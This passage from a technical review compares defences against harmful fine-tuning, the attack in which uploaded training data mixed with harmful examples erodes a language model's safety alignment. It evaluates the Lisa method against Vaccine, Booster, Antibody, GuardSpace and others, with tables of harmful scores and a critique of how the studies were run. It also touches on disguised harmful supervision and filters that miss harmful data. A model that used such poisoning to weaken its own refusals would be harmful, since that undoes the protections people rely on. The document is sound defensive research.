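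The AlpacaEval test had only 122 prompts, so the loss of 4.3 points amounts to four or five answers, too few to tell whether Lisa hurts general helpfulness. Vaccine matched Lisa's harmful score of 33.0 on this task, but its win rate fell to 10.68%.

### Larger and smaller uploads

Upload size matters as much as the harmful ratio. The next table keeps the ratio at 10% and varies the number of SST-2 examples.

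| Examples uploaded | Harmful score, ordinary | Harmful score, VLGuard | Harmful score, Lisa | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, Lisa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44.7 | 39.7 | 34.8 | 95.07 | 91.28 |
| 2,000 | 51.0 | 43.8 | 34.9 | 95.18 | 93.23 |
| 3,000 | 51.4 | 44.0 | 35.4 | 95.41 | 94.01 |
| 4,000 | 52.0 | 44.1 | 37.1 | 95.53 | 94.61 |
| 5,000 | 51.6 | 43.9 | 40.2 | 94.95 | 94.84 |

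With up to 3,000 examples, Lisa kept the model almost as safe as it was before fine-tuning, but with more, the harmful score rose. This fits the idea that a model under the penalty moves in stages, from one checkpoint to the next. A job with 1,000 examples has 4,000 steps, or about four cycles, while a job with 5,000 has about 20 cycles. The extra cycles let the model learn the reviews properly, but also learn more from the harmful examples.

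VLGuard's score stopped rising at 2,000 examples, so Lisa's lead over it shrank from 8.9 points to 3.7. Huang and colleagues tested no more than 5,000 examples, but if these trends continued, VLGuard would overtake Lisa on somewhat larger uploads.

Vaccine is a good alternative to Lisa for small fine-tuning datasets. With 1,000 examples, it scored 34.6, about the same as Lisa, and its accuracy was 2.3 points higher.

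On the 100 benign-looking but damaging Alpaca examples, Lisa's score stayed at 33.9, seven answers out of 1,000 better than ordinary fine-tuning. At the usual batch size and 20 epochs, the job would last 400 steps, less than half of one user block, so it would hardly test alternation. A provider can't conclude from this result that Lisa protects against benign-looking data, because ordinary fine-tuning did almost no damage.

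### Combining Lisa with other defences

Huang and colleagues also ran Lisa on a model hardened with Vaccine. The combination scored 27.9 on clean data, 32.3 with 10% harmful data and 37.6 with 30%. Its average over the five ratios was 32.86, compared with 39.58 for Lisa alone and 46.86 for Vaccine alone. Its accuracy averaged 93.97%, 0.78 points below that of Lisa alone.

Most of that improvement came from Vaccine making the model safer before fine-tuning, and Lisa kept fine-tuning from erasing that advantage. The Vaccine model scored 28.5 before fine-tuning, 5.4 points lower than the ordinary aligned model. After fine-tuning, Vaccine and Lisa together scored 6.7 points lower than Lisa alone.

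Alternating can also be combined with filtering. Huang and colleagues used the BeaverTails moderation model to remove harmful examples from the uploaded data, then trained on the rest.

| Harmful ratio before filtering | Ordinary | Lisa | Filter, then ordinary | Filter, then Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.2 | 37.3 | 35.0 | 34.2 |
| 20% | 46.3 | 38.9 | 38.8 | 33.7 |
| 50% | 46.2 | 41.3 | 41.2 | 33.7 |
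| 80% | 45.4 | 40.8 | 43.2 | 35.5 |
| 100% | 45.5 | 41.3 | 37.2 | 33.8 |
| Average | 45.92 | 39.92 | 39.08 | 34.18 |

Filtering followed by ordinary fine-tuning did about as well as Lisa alone. With 10% harmful data, the filter missed about 39 of the 500 harmful examples, and adding Lisa lowered the score by 0.8 points. Adding Lisa after filtering became useful when much more of the upload was harmful. At 50%, the filter would miss about 190 harmful examples, and adding Lisa lowered the score by 7.5 points.

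These figures probably overstate how well the filter works, because the same moderation model chose which examples to remove and judged the final answers. If it fails to recognize some kind of harmful answer, examples of that kind stay in the upload, and it also misses the answers that the fine-tuned model learned from them. A second judge would have been a useful check.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) later reported the strongest combination in *Booster*, where they ran Lisa on a model already trained to resist simulated harmful fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B on GSM8K and averaged the results over shares of harmful data from 5% to 20%.

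| Method | Harmful score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.60 | 15.55 |
| Lisa | 10.38 | 12.00 |
| Booster | 11.48 | 18.05 |
| Booster and Lisa | 1.88 | 13.83 |

The combination also worked well on larger uploads. With 2,000 examples, Booster alone scored 38.5, Lisa alone 9.8, and the two together 2.0. Gemma2-9B and Qwen2-7B scored below 2 with the combination and solved slightly more problems than with ordinary fine-tuning. On Llama2-7B, accuracy was 4.2 points lower with the combination than with Booster alone.

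Adding more defences doesn't always lower the harmful score. In *Antidote*, Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models and then pruned weights associated with harmful answers. Pruning gave an average harmful score of 63.43 after ordinary fine-tuning, 61.20 after Lisa, and 62.67 when combined with both Vaccine and Lisa. These differences are all roughly the size of the noise.

### How far to trust the numbers

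The *Lisa* tables have no error bars. NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, asks authors whether they report error bars, and Huang and colleagues answered yes, citing "repetitive experiments in different settings". But testing another model or share of harmful data doesn't show how much a result would vary if they repeated the same run with a new random seed.

The choice of test prompts alone gives a score near 50 a 95% margin of error of about 3 points either way, and the difference between two scores a margin of a little over 4 points. Lisa's 11.4-point lead over ordinary fine-tuning far exceeds that margin. Its 3.7-point lead over VLGuard at 10% harmful data falls within it, but Lisa also led at 5%, 20% and 30%, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The 64% figure for prevented harm is much less precise than it looks because it combines three noisy scores, which are compatible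 with anything from about 45% to 85%.

Differences between experiments are a bigger worry, and they make it safer to compare results within one table than between tables. With 10% harmful data, ordinary fine-tuning scored 51.6 in the main table and 46.2 in the filtering table, though the job should be the same. The filtering table is also 6.2 points lower at 20%, 6.0 at 50% and 7.1 at 100%. Such a consistent gap looks like the result of a change in the set-up, perhaps a different aligned model, rather than random variation. Lisa's scores were only about 3 points lower in the filtering table, so its lead at 10% was 8.9 points there instead of 11.4. For an entirely harmful upload, its lead was 4.2 points instead of 8.5.

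Some of the averages in the text are also wrong. Huang and colleagues write that adding Lisa to Vaccine reduced the average harmful score by 23%, but the table shows a reduction of 14 points, or 30% of Vaccine's score. For the four tasks on Mistral, they report a reduction of 11.17%, but the table shows 9.72 points. The errors go in both directions, so they look like carelessness or numbers left over from older runs.

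These points don't cast doubt on the main result, which is that Lisa was safer than ordinary fine-tuning in every test with openly harmful data, on three models and four tasks. The exact size of the benefit is much less certain.

### Later tests with different starting points

Lisa's first author has since co-written several papers that use Lisa as a baseline for a newer defence. *Antidote* and *Booster* again used Llama2-7B and SST-2. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) used SST-2 with Gemma 3 4B, a chat model that Google had already aligned. The table shows the harmful scores.

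| Experiment | Training | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Antidote* | Ordinary | 52.3 | 76.7 | 79.0 | 79.4 |
| | Lisa | 53.0 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 68.2 |
| *Booster* | Ordinary | 1.3 | 21.9 | 33.7 | 61.7 |
| | Lisa | 0.9 | 14.5 | 23.7 | 39.1 |
| *SafeGrad* | Ordinary | – | 34.9 | 51.0 | 54.1 |
| | Lisa | – | 13.1 | 26.8 | 43.3 |

Lisa helped at every tested share of harmful data above zero. As the share rose from 5% to 20%, Lisa's score rose by 7.3 points in *Antidote*, close to the 6.0 points in the original test. It rose much more in the other two experiments, by 24.6 points in *Booster* and 30.2 in *SafeGrad*.

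The *Booster* results are the most informative about the effect of more harmful data, because the model initially gave flagged answers to only about 1% of harmful prompts. With 20% harmful data, that rate rose to 39% even with Lisa. With 10% harmful data, Lisa prevented 31% of the added harm, measured from the clean score, which is less than half the share it prevented in the original experiment.

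A weak penalty could explain part of the gap. For *Booster*, Huang and colleagues tried four values of $\rho$ between 0.001 and 1 and chose 0.01, which had no visible effect on safety in the original sweep on SST-2. *Booster* used a different adapter and batch size, so the same $\rho$ might not have the same effect, but these runs may have been closer to plain BSO than to Lisa as tested in 2024.

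Upload size mattered more than before. At a harmful ratio of 10%, Lisa's score rose from 10.6 with 500 examples to 51.5 with 2,500, while the score for ordinary fine-tuning rose from 13.6 to 75.3.

On GSM8K, Lisa was much safer and consistently worse at the task. With 10% harmful data it cut Gemma2-9B's harmful score from 26.4 to 6.2 and Qwen2-7B's from 37.9 to 4.4, and each model lost about five points of accuracy. (*Booster* gives two different sets of GSM8K results for Llama2-7B at the default ratio. In the comparison of tasks, the scores for ordinary fine-tuning match the 5% results exactly, so they probably belong to that ratio.)

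### Safety at equal accuracy

A defence can look effective just because it slows down learning. Comparing Lisa with ordinary fine-tuning at a lower learning rate would test for this, and *Antidote* contains the numbers for that comparison. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on GSM8K with 20% harmful data at several learning rates.

| Training | Learning rate | Harmful score | Accuracy (%) |
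|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.000001 | 70.3 | 14.0 |
| Ordinary | 0.00001 | 80.1 | 23.1 |
| Lisa | 0.00001 | 64.4 | 13.6 |
| Ordinary | 0.0001 | 77.8 | 21.9 |
| Lisa | 0.0001 | 73.2 | 21.9 |

At a learning rate of 0.00001, Lisa was 15.7 points safer than ordinary fine-tuning, but it solved far fewer problems. Ordinary fine-tuning at a tenth of that rate solved about as many problems as Lisa, and Lisa was then only 5.9 points safer. At a rate of 0.0001, the two methods were equally accurate and Lisa was 4.6 points safer. So Lisa had a real advantage here, but almost two thirds of the 15.7 points came from learning less.

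Varying the length of training gives nearly the same result. After five epochs at the higher learning rate, the Lisa model had learned almost no mathematics, with 4.5% accuracy and a harmful score of 54.8. By ten epochs it had learned the task but lost most of the protection, with 21.7% accuracy and a harmful score of 71.5, compared with 21.0% and 76.5 after one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning.

The same problem appeared on film reviews when uploads were small. With 1,000 examples, Lisa reached only 33.72% accuracy, and it needed 3,000 to get above 90%. A provider who didn't check the accuracy would think its harmful score of 52.4 at 1,000 examples showed excellent protection. Lisa reached 91.28% accuracy with the same number of examples in the original experiment, so the penalty was probably too strong for the new set-up.

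All of these runs used a single seed, and a 5-point gap is only slightly larger than the margin of error. But three comparisons at similar accuracy gave advantages of 4.6, 5.0 and 5.9 points, so a modest benefit is more plausible than none.

### Chat models and plain mixing

Lisa outperformed mixing in the original experiment, but Yi and colleagues found the reverse on Gemma 3 4B. SafeInstruct, which mixes safety examples into the uploaded data, scored 3.1 with 5% harmful data, 16.7 with 10% and 37.5 with 25%, while Lisa scored 13.1, 26.8 and 44.5 (lower is better). Both methods used the same 100 safety examples and had almost the same accuracy.

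The fine-tuning jobs were probably too short for long blocks. Ten epochs on 1,000 examples in batches of ten is 1,000 steps, so with a 100/900 split Lisa would complete only one cycle. Mixing the data would include safety examples throughout training. The comparison may therefore reflect block length more than the penalty.

To find out why the harmful ratio matters so much, Yi and colleagues also measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient on user data and the gradient on alignment data. A negative value means that a small step to fit one dataset raises the loss on the other. The cosine was 0.02 when the user data was clean, −0.05 when a quarter of it was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was. Training on clean film reviews therefore hardly interferes with training on refusals, but the conflict grows with the harmful share.

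Lisa's penalty doesn't remove that conflict, because it restrains movement equally in every direction. *SafeGrad* removes only the part of each user-data step that opposes the alignment gradient, and it trains the model to match the original model's probabilities on the safety examples. Its harmful score stayed between 3.3 and 4.4 as the share of harmful data rose from 5% to 25%. Together, the two changes did far better than Lisa, but they require computing both gradients at every step.

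Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results for Lisa in *Surgery*. They trained all the weights of Llama 3 8B Instruct on 1,000 GSM8K examples. With 10% harmful data, Lisa cut the harmful score from 27.6 to 14.8 and raised accuracy from 64.7% to 69.5%. The harmful score was also 14.8 with 20% harmful data, and rose to 20.1 with 40%. The learning rate was low and training lasted only five epochs, which helps any method that depends on staying close to the aligned model.

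The result didn't carry over to every model. On Qwen2.5-14B, Lisa reduced the harmful score from 27.3 to 17.2 and lost 4.3 points of accuracy. On Gemma 2 9B, it raised the harmful score to 32.2, from 27.3 with ordinary fine-tuning, and lost 2.1 points of accuracy. Lisa had cut Gemma 2 9B's harmful score by three quarters in the *Booster* experiments, but those runs trained a LoRA adapter on a model that the researchers had aligned themselves. Either difference could explain the conflicting results. Settings that work for one version of a model may not work for another.

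Liu and colleagues also tested the Llama 3 models on harmful requests from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two benchmarks unrelated to BeaverTails. Both the alignment data and the harmful examples came from BeaverTails. Lisa reduced the harmful score by 46% on BeaverTails prompts, but by 28% on HarmBench and 26% on SORRY-Bench. We would expect this pattern if rehearsing refusals works best on the kinds of requests the alignment data covers.

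## Tests by other research groups

Researchers who propose a new defence against harmful fine-tuning now routinely compare it with Lisa. Their tests show how well Lisa works when other people set it up, but most of these researchers wanted another method to perform better. Hossain and colleagues are an exception, because their toolkit, SafeTuneBed, compares existing defences and includes none of their own.

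### Seven tasks on one chat model

Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. Their seven tasks covered film reviews, news sorting, school mathematics, dialogue summaries, database queries and two collections of general instructions, Alpaca and Dolly. They ran each task with 0%, 5% and 30% harmful data from BeaverTails. For Lisa, they set $\rho$ to 1 throughout and used shorter blocks for the shorter tasks.

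The researchers measured the attack success rate on AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained none of the typical refusal phrases on a list, such as "I cannot". On a second set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

After fine-tuning on Alpaca with 30% harmful data, the attack success rate was 18.6% with Lisa and 38.5% with both ordinary fine-tuning and Vaccine. The average rating was 2.01 with Lisa, 3.53 with ordinary fine-tuning and 3.28 with Vaccine. Lisa protected less well on some other tasks, where its attack success rate reached 49% with the same share of harmful data, while the rate for ordinary fine-tuning passed 62%.

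Lisa may have done well on Alpaca because training ended during or soon after a block of alignment steps. One pass through 50,098 examples in batches of 64 takes about 783 steps, and a full cycle of the chosen split, with 75 alignment steps and 675 user steps, takes 750. If the 783 steps included the alignment steps, the last 33 used alignment data. If the alignment steps were extra, the model returned to alignment data for 75 steps and then saw only 108 more batches of user data. On film reviews with the usual 100/900 split, as many as 900 user steps follow the last alignment step.

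Models trained with Lisa had about the same general ability as models trained with ordinary fine-tuning. Both scored about 46% on MMLU and about 7 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. These benchmarks don't measure how well the models learned the customer's task, so the Lisa models could still be safer partly because they learned less of it.

On clean data, Lisa made the model less safe than ordinary fine-tuning did on at least one task. Attack success rates reached 39% with Lisa, compared with at most 25% with ordinary fine-tuning. GPT-4o-mini's average ratings, where higher means less safe, reached 3.04 with Lisa and no more than 2.64 with ordinary fine-tuning.

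### Why Lisa might do harm on clean data

Hossain and colleagues don't explain this result. One hypothesis is that the alignment data was weaker than the safety training the model already had. Meta's chat model had learned to refuse firmly through extensive training. A safe answer in BeaverTails only has to be harmless, so it may discuss a dangerous request in general terms instead of refusing it. Training on such answers could teach the model to engage with requests it used to refuse.

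A related hypothesis is that the alignment data was new to the model. In the original experiments, the model had already trained on the alignment examples when fine-tuning began, but Llama 2 Chat had not. The alignment blocks would have changed Llama 2 Chat's weights even when the user data had not weakened its safety, and further fine-tuning of any kind can weaken a chat model's refusals.

The keyword list could also be at fault, since it counts a harmless answer as a successful attack if the answer contains no refusal phrase. But it can't be the whole cause, because Zhang and colleagues, who developed a defence called GuardSpace, found the same pattern when they used the BeaverTails moderation model instead to judge answers from Llama 2 7B Chat. The original chat model had a harmful score of 2.4. On clean GSM8K data, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score to 8.8 and Lisa raised it to 14.4.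 Nearly all the group's scores are multiples of 0.4, which suggests that they used 250 test prompts. If so, the 5.6-point gap between Lisa and ordinary fine-tuning is about two standard errors.

The problem didn't appear when researchers had aligned a raw model themselves, using the same kind of data that Lisa later rehearsed. With clean data, Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, measured harmful scores of 1.4 with Lisa and 2.2 with ordinary fine-tuning. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, report 0.9 and 1.3, and *Antibody* reports 0.95 and 2.05. These results fit both hypotheses about the alignment data, but the studies also differ in model, task and learning rate.

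None of these studies tests the hypotheses directly. A provider could test them by running Lisa on clean data twice, once with BeaverTails answers and once with the chat model's own refusals of the same prompts. If the alignment data is the problem, the model from the second run should be at least as safe as one from ordinary fine-tuning. Dark Experience Replay avoids the problem in a similar way, by storing the aligned model's own output scores.

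### Starting from a base model or a chat model

Zhang and colleagues ran two versions of Lisa. One started from the base model and aligned it first, and the other started from Meta's chat model. The table shows harmful scores for GSM8K uploads of 1,000 examples, and accuracy averaged over the five harmful ratios.

| Training | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
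| Ordinary fine-tuning | 8.8 | 40.8 | 56.0 | 34.0 | 60.0 | 24.5 |
| SafeInstruct | 5.2 | 13.2 | 17.6 | 37.2 | 43.6 | 21.0 |
| Lisa, base model | 39.6 | 32.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 31.2 | 21.3 |
| Lisa, chat model | 14.4 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 21.6 | 23.6 | 20.8 |
| GuardSpace | 2.8 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 25.9 |

Lisa produced safer models when it started from the chat model rather than the base model, at every ratio of harmful data. Starting from the base model, its harmfulness score was already 39.6 on clean data and didn't rise as the harmful share grew, so the base model's weak initial alignment probably explains most of that score.

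When Lisa started from the chat model, its score rose slowly as the share of harmful data increased. At 20% harmful data, the score was 21.2 points above the original chat model's, but 12 of those points also appeared with clean data. If better alignment data removed that 12-point increase, Lisa might look much stronger in this test.

GuardSpace limits how much fine-tuning can change the model's response to harmful prompts. Before fine-tuning, it runs a few hundred harmful prompts through the model and records the activity in each layer. It then trains only the parts of the weights that matter least for those prompts, and projects each change so that the recorded activity stays almost the same. The projection provides nearly all the protection. Without it, the harmful score rose from 3.6 to 52.0 when 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful.

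The comparison has several weaknesses. GuardSpace used adapters of rank 128, while the baselines used rank 8, and the extra capacity may have helped its accuracy. SafeInstruct received one safety example for every ten harmful ones, or ten in total when 10% of the upload was harmful. For the chat version of Lisa, Zhang and colleagues mention training on BeaverTails with a proximal term but don't mention switching between datasets. The model must have trained on the customer's data too, because its accuracy on film reviews rose from 28.9% to 93.6%, but readers can't tell how the two datasets alternated.

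The results are also quite noisy. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 56.0 with 10% harmful data, 34.0 with 15% and 60.0 with 20%, and the increase from 10% to 15% is unlikely to have made the model safer.

On the other two tasks, with 10% harmful data, Lisa starting from the chat model cut the harmful score from 48.0 to 5.6 on film reviews but only from 17.6 to 16.8 on news sorting. GuardSpace scored 1.2 and 2.4, respectively.

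### When every method gets the same filter

A provider can also filter out harmful examples before training. Ham and colleagues tested each baseline with and without this filtering, which makes their comparison one of the fairer ones.

In the Refusal-Teacher defence, the provider first trains a separate model to refuse harmful prompts and to have clearly different internal activations for harmful and harmless prompts. This teacher removes user examples whose prompts look harmful. To make the customer's model, the provider trains the base model on the remaining examples and also trains it to match the teacher's token probabilities on alignment prompts.

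The next table gives harmful scores for Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on GSM8K uploads of 1,000 examples. The joint-training row shows the base model trained on equal amounts of user and alignment data, without a teacher or filter.

| Method | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.2 | 16.2 | 57.3 | 71.3 | 39.3 |
| SafeInstruct | 1.0 | 6.4 | 30.9 | 53.7 | 41.9 |
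| Lisa | 1.4 | 5.3 | 25.9 | 49.2 | 37.8 |
| Joint training from base | 0.7 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 7.3 | 46.5 |
| Filter, then ordinary | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 41.3 |
| Filter, then Lisa | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 36.5 |
| Refusal-Teacher | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 47.0 |

Without a filter, Lisa cut the harmful score by two thirds when 10% of the data was harmful and by less than a third when 50% was. Filtering left little harmfulness for Lisa to reduce. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning with a filter, Lisa with a filter had an average harmful score 0.4 points lower, but its accuracy was 4.8 points worse.

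This filter was unusually well suited to the task, though, because Ham and colleagues built it by fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier, on BeaverTails and Alpaca, and all the harmful examples in the uploads also came from BeaverTails. In a separate test on BeaverTails prompts, Llama Guard without that training had an F1 score of 64.1, while the Refusal-Teacher model scored 93.4. (F1 combines missed harmful prompts and false alarms, and 100 is perfect.) A provider would probably miss more harmful examples if they were unlike the filter's training data.

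Filters can also remove legitimate data. The teacher caught at least 99.9% of harmful prompts in every task but wrongly removed 23% of the harmless general instructions, compared with 2.3% of the mathematics problems.

General instructions were also the one case in which Lisa clearly helped after filtering. On AlpacaEval with filtered data, ordinary fine-tuning had a harmful score of 46.5 and a helpfulness score of 67.9, while Lisa had 8.6 and 61.2. This fits the finding that harmless general instructions weaken refusals more than narrow tasks do, because a filter for harmful examples can't prevent that damage. But filtering also raised ordinary fine-tuning's harmful score from 23.7 to 46.5 and its helpfulness from 32.7 to 67.9. Such large changes suggest that something else differed between the runs, and the AlpacaEval results, unlike those for the other tasks, have no error range.

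The joint-training result may matter more for alternation than Refusal-Teacher does. At 10% harmful data, joint training had a harmful score of 1.2 and an accuracy of 47.9%, while Lisa had 5.3 and 38.9%. Ham and colleagues argue that a separate alignment stage leaves the model with weights that adapt poorly to the customer's task. Joint training also benefits from using alignment data for half of its examples. A provider can copy this method only if it has the raw base model, and the customer would lose any other abilities that chat training had added.

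### Weighting each of the customer's examples

Lisa gives harmful and harmless user examples equal influence. Two competing methods are designed to reduce the influence of the harmful ones without requiring an outright decision about which to remove.

Hu and colleagues call their version Bayesian Data Scheduler. It gives each user example a weight and adjusts the weights during fine-tuning, while the model also trains on a batch of alignment data at every step. An example's weight falls when its loss is above the weighted average and rises when its loss is below. This tends to reduce the weight of harmful examples, since they tend to have a high loss under a model that also trains on alignment data.

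On Llama 2 7B with film reviews, the harmful score stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 for uploads with up to 20% harmful data. With 90%, the score was 1.5, and the model labelled 92.9% of reviews correctly. Lisa's score rose from 0.9 on clean data to 39.1 with 20% harmful data. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that Lisa has no way to reduce the weight of harmful data. Lisa would need more alignment data as the harmful share grows, and the provider doesn't know that share.

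That criticism is sound, but the figures aren't a new test of Lisa. The scores for Lisa and for ordinary fine-tuning are identical to those in *Booster* at 0%, 5%, 10% and 20% harmful data. Both papers also chose a $\rho$ of 0.01 after searching the same four values. Hu and colleagues almost certainly reused the earlier results, so these runs count as one test. Li Shen, one of Hu's coauthors, has also written papers with Lisa's first author.

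The scheduler also trains on equal numbers of alignment and user batches, whereas Lisa with a 100/900 split trains on one alignment batch for every nine user batches. Some of the scheduler's advantage could therefore come from the extra alignment data rather than the weights.

During alignment, Antibody moves the model's parameters to a region where the loss on harmful examples is flat, so these examples produce small gradients later. During fine-tuning, it compares the probability the model assigns to the customer's answer with the probability it assigns to a stock refusal, and gives little weight to examples where the refusal is more likely.

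The researchers ran each method with three random seeds, except on AlpacaEval. The table shows their results for Llama 2 7B with 20% harmful data, with task performance in brackets.

| Method | Film reviews | News | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.3 (92.7) | 34.6 (85.4) | 23.9 (10.9) | 39.5 (61.4) |
| Vaccine | 44.2 (91.7) | 39.7 (82.4) | 23.6 (11.7) | 55.9 (54.3) |
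| Booster | 14.3 (92.6) | 15.9 (86.7) | 9.1 (16.3) | 36.9 (65.2) |
| Lisa | 22.9 (92.5) | 20.9 (84.5) | 5.9 (9.2) | 11.4 (57.6) |
| Antibody | 1.5 (93.6) | 1.2 (87.3) | 1.2 (15.1) | 24.2 (58.1) |

Antibody was much safer than Lisa on the three narrow tasks. But Lisa was the safest method on general instructions, with less than half of Antibody's harmful score and almost the same helpfulness.

Lisa also held up well on GSM8K as the share of harmful data rose. Its score went from 0.95 with clean data to 8.2 with 25% harmful data, compared with 2.1 to 27.9 for ordinary fine-tuning and 1.4 to 13.5 for Booster, while Antibody's score never exceeded 1.3.

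This comparison is between a two-stage defence, Antibody, and a one-stage defence, Lisa. Antibody's alignment stage uses harmful examples that Lisa doesn't use. Lisa on a model hardened with Booster would be a closer match. That combination averaged 1.88 on GSM8K in the *Booster* experiments, but *Antibody* doesn't include it in its main comparisons.

### Harmful data that the provider didn't expect

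In most of these tests, the alignment data and the harmful uploads came from the same source. In their 2026 paper on temporary jailbreaking, Ham and colleagues assumed instead that the harmful prompts in an upload differ from those in the provider's safety data.

Buffer-and-Reinforce is a defence that makes the model comply with harmful requests during fine-tuning, so the model has little left to learn from harmful user examples. To explain why this works, its developers estimated a direction in weight space that makes Llama 3 8B Instruct safer, and checked whether training examples push the weights along it or against it. In the normal chat model, both harmful examples and ordinary mathematics problems pushed against it in the first half of the layers. In the jailbroken model, the push was close to zero for both, while the gradients for learning mathematics stayed about as large as before.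 Lisa tries to undo the effect of harmful gradients after they have changed the weights, whereas Buffer-and-Reinforce keeps those gradients small from the start.

The researchers tuned Lisa properly in this study, and at the chosen $\rho$ its harmful score on GSM8K with 10% harmful data was 26.8. Lisa scored only 5.3 in the Refusal-Teacher study, which has the same first author, Seokil Ham, and used the same task, upload size and share of harmful data on a model of the same family. The mismatch between alignment data and harmful data may explain part of this gap, as may the switch from a model the researchers had aligned themselves to Meta's chat model.

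In a June 2026 paper, An and colleagues study a harder threat, in which harmful supervision is hidden inside training examples that look legitimate overall. A filter or weight that applies to an entire example can't remove the harmful part without also losing the useful part.

Lisa doesn't try to recognise harmful examples, so an attacker gains nothing by disguising them. But it trains on disguised examples as fully as on any others, and only the penalty and any alignment data that happens to contradict what they teach can limit the damage.

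In the same paper's test with 100 openly harmful examples, the model trained with Lisa still complied with 60.9% of harmful requests. However, the job ran for only about 50 steps, which left little time to alternate between alignment data and user data.

### Where the studies agree

Most of the studies used GSM8K, so it is the best task for comparing them. The next table covers four of these studies, each at its default harmful ratio.

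| Study and rival | Model | Harmful ratio | Harmful score: ordinary / Lisa / rival | Accuracy (%): ordinary / Lisa / rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ham and colleagues, Refusal-Teacher | Llama 3 8B | 10% | 16.2 / 5.3 / 1.0 | 39.9 / 38.9 / 49.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, GuardSpace | Llama 2 7B Chat | 10% | 56.0 / 16.0 / 3.6 | 23.8 / 19.4 / 28.0 |
| Hu and colleagues, Bayesian Data Scheduler | Llama 2 7B | 10% | 14.8 / 5.1 / 2.0 | 15.2 / 12.0 / 18.3 |
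| *Antibody* | Llama 2 7B | 20% | 23.9 / 5.9 / 1.2 | 10.9 / 9.2 / 15.1 |

Lisa reduced the harmful score by 66% to 76% in all four rows, although the starting scores ranged from 14.8 to 56.0. It also lowered accuracy in every row. Ham and colleagues' study and *Antibody* also report better safety and worse mathematics in tests on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B.

Results on the narrower tasks vary much more. On film reviews, Lisa reduced the harmful score by 30% in Hu and colleagues' table and by 88% in Zhang and colleagues'. On news sorting, the reductions range from 5% to 50%.

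Compared with other defences, Lisa does best on general instructions. It beat Vaccine and Booster by a wide margin on AlpacaEval in all three studies that compared them on it. Two of these results came from fine-tuning jobs that lasted 100 epochs. Protection that a provider adds only before fine-tuning may wear off over such a long job, while Lisa keeps returning to the alignment data.

Whether Lisa beats plain mixing depends on the set-up. In the Refusal-Teacher study, mixing in safety examples gave lower harmful scores than Lisa on film reviews (7.9 against 18.3) and news sorting (6.8 against 13.3). Lisa's score was slightly lower on mathematics and far lower on AlpacaEval (10.1 against 33.0). In the GuardSpace study, mixing was safer with clean data and with 5% harmful data, and Lisa was safer with 15% and 20%.

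The effect of upload size isn't settled. When Ham and colleagues raised the number of GSM8K examples from 1,000 to 2,500, Lisa's harmful score rose from 5.3 to 11.3, while ordinary fine-tuning's rose from 16.2 to 63.2. In the *Booster* experiments on film reviews, which used a very weak penalty, Lisa's score had risen above 50 by 2,500 examples.

### How fair the comparisons are

The inventors of a new defence have a reason to report weak baselines, and they can do so without being dishonest. They have spent months improving their own method, but they may run a baseline only once, using settings from an earlier paper.

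Lisa's scores can depend heavily on $\rho$. In Ham and colleagues' tuning run, Lisa's harmful score was twice as high with the original default of 1 as with 10. Hossain and colleagues kept the default throughout, the runs that Hu and colleagues reused never went above 1, and the main texts of the Refusal-Teacher paper and *Antibody* don't give Lisa's $\rho$. Some of Lisa's published scores are therefore probably worse than those a provider that tuned $\rho$ carefully would get.

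The competing methods also tend to use more resources, such as a filter, a second model, harmful examples to train against or a larger share of alignment data. All four competing methods in the GSM8K table reached higher accuracy on the task than ordinary fine-tuning. This is good for customers, but it suggests that the methods benefited from changes that have little to do with safety. A fair test would give Lisa the same filter, amount of alignment data and starting model, tune each method with the same number of trial runs, and compare harmful scores at equal accuracy.

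Harmful scores from different judges can't be compared directly. Hossain and colleagues' keyword test takes words like "illegal" as signs of a refusal. In one of their published examples, the model declined to crack encrypted passwords but then gave related code. The answer contains "I cannot", so the keyword test would count it as a refusal, while GPT-4o-mini gave it a 3 out of 5. The studies in the GSM8K table all used the BeaverTails moderation model, but on different prompts and on models with different starting scores. So an 18.6% attack success rate in SafeTuneBed doesn't mean that Lisa did worse there than in a study that reports a harmful score of 16.0.

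Even the choice of tasks differs from paper to paper. Hossain and colleagues looked at 24 recent defences and found that over 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets used for no other defence.

All the models in these studies are fairly old and small, with seven to nine billion parameters. Llama 2 came out in July 2023, Llama 3 8B in April 2024, and Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B in June 2024. A provider can't tell from these tests how Lisa would perform on the much larger models that companies released in 2026, or on models that reason at length before they answer.
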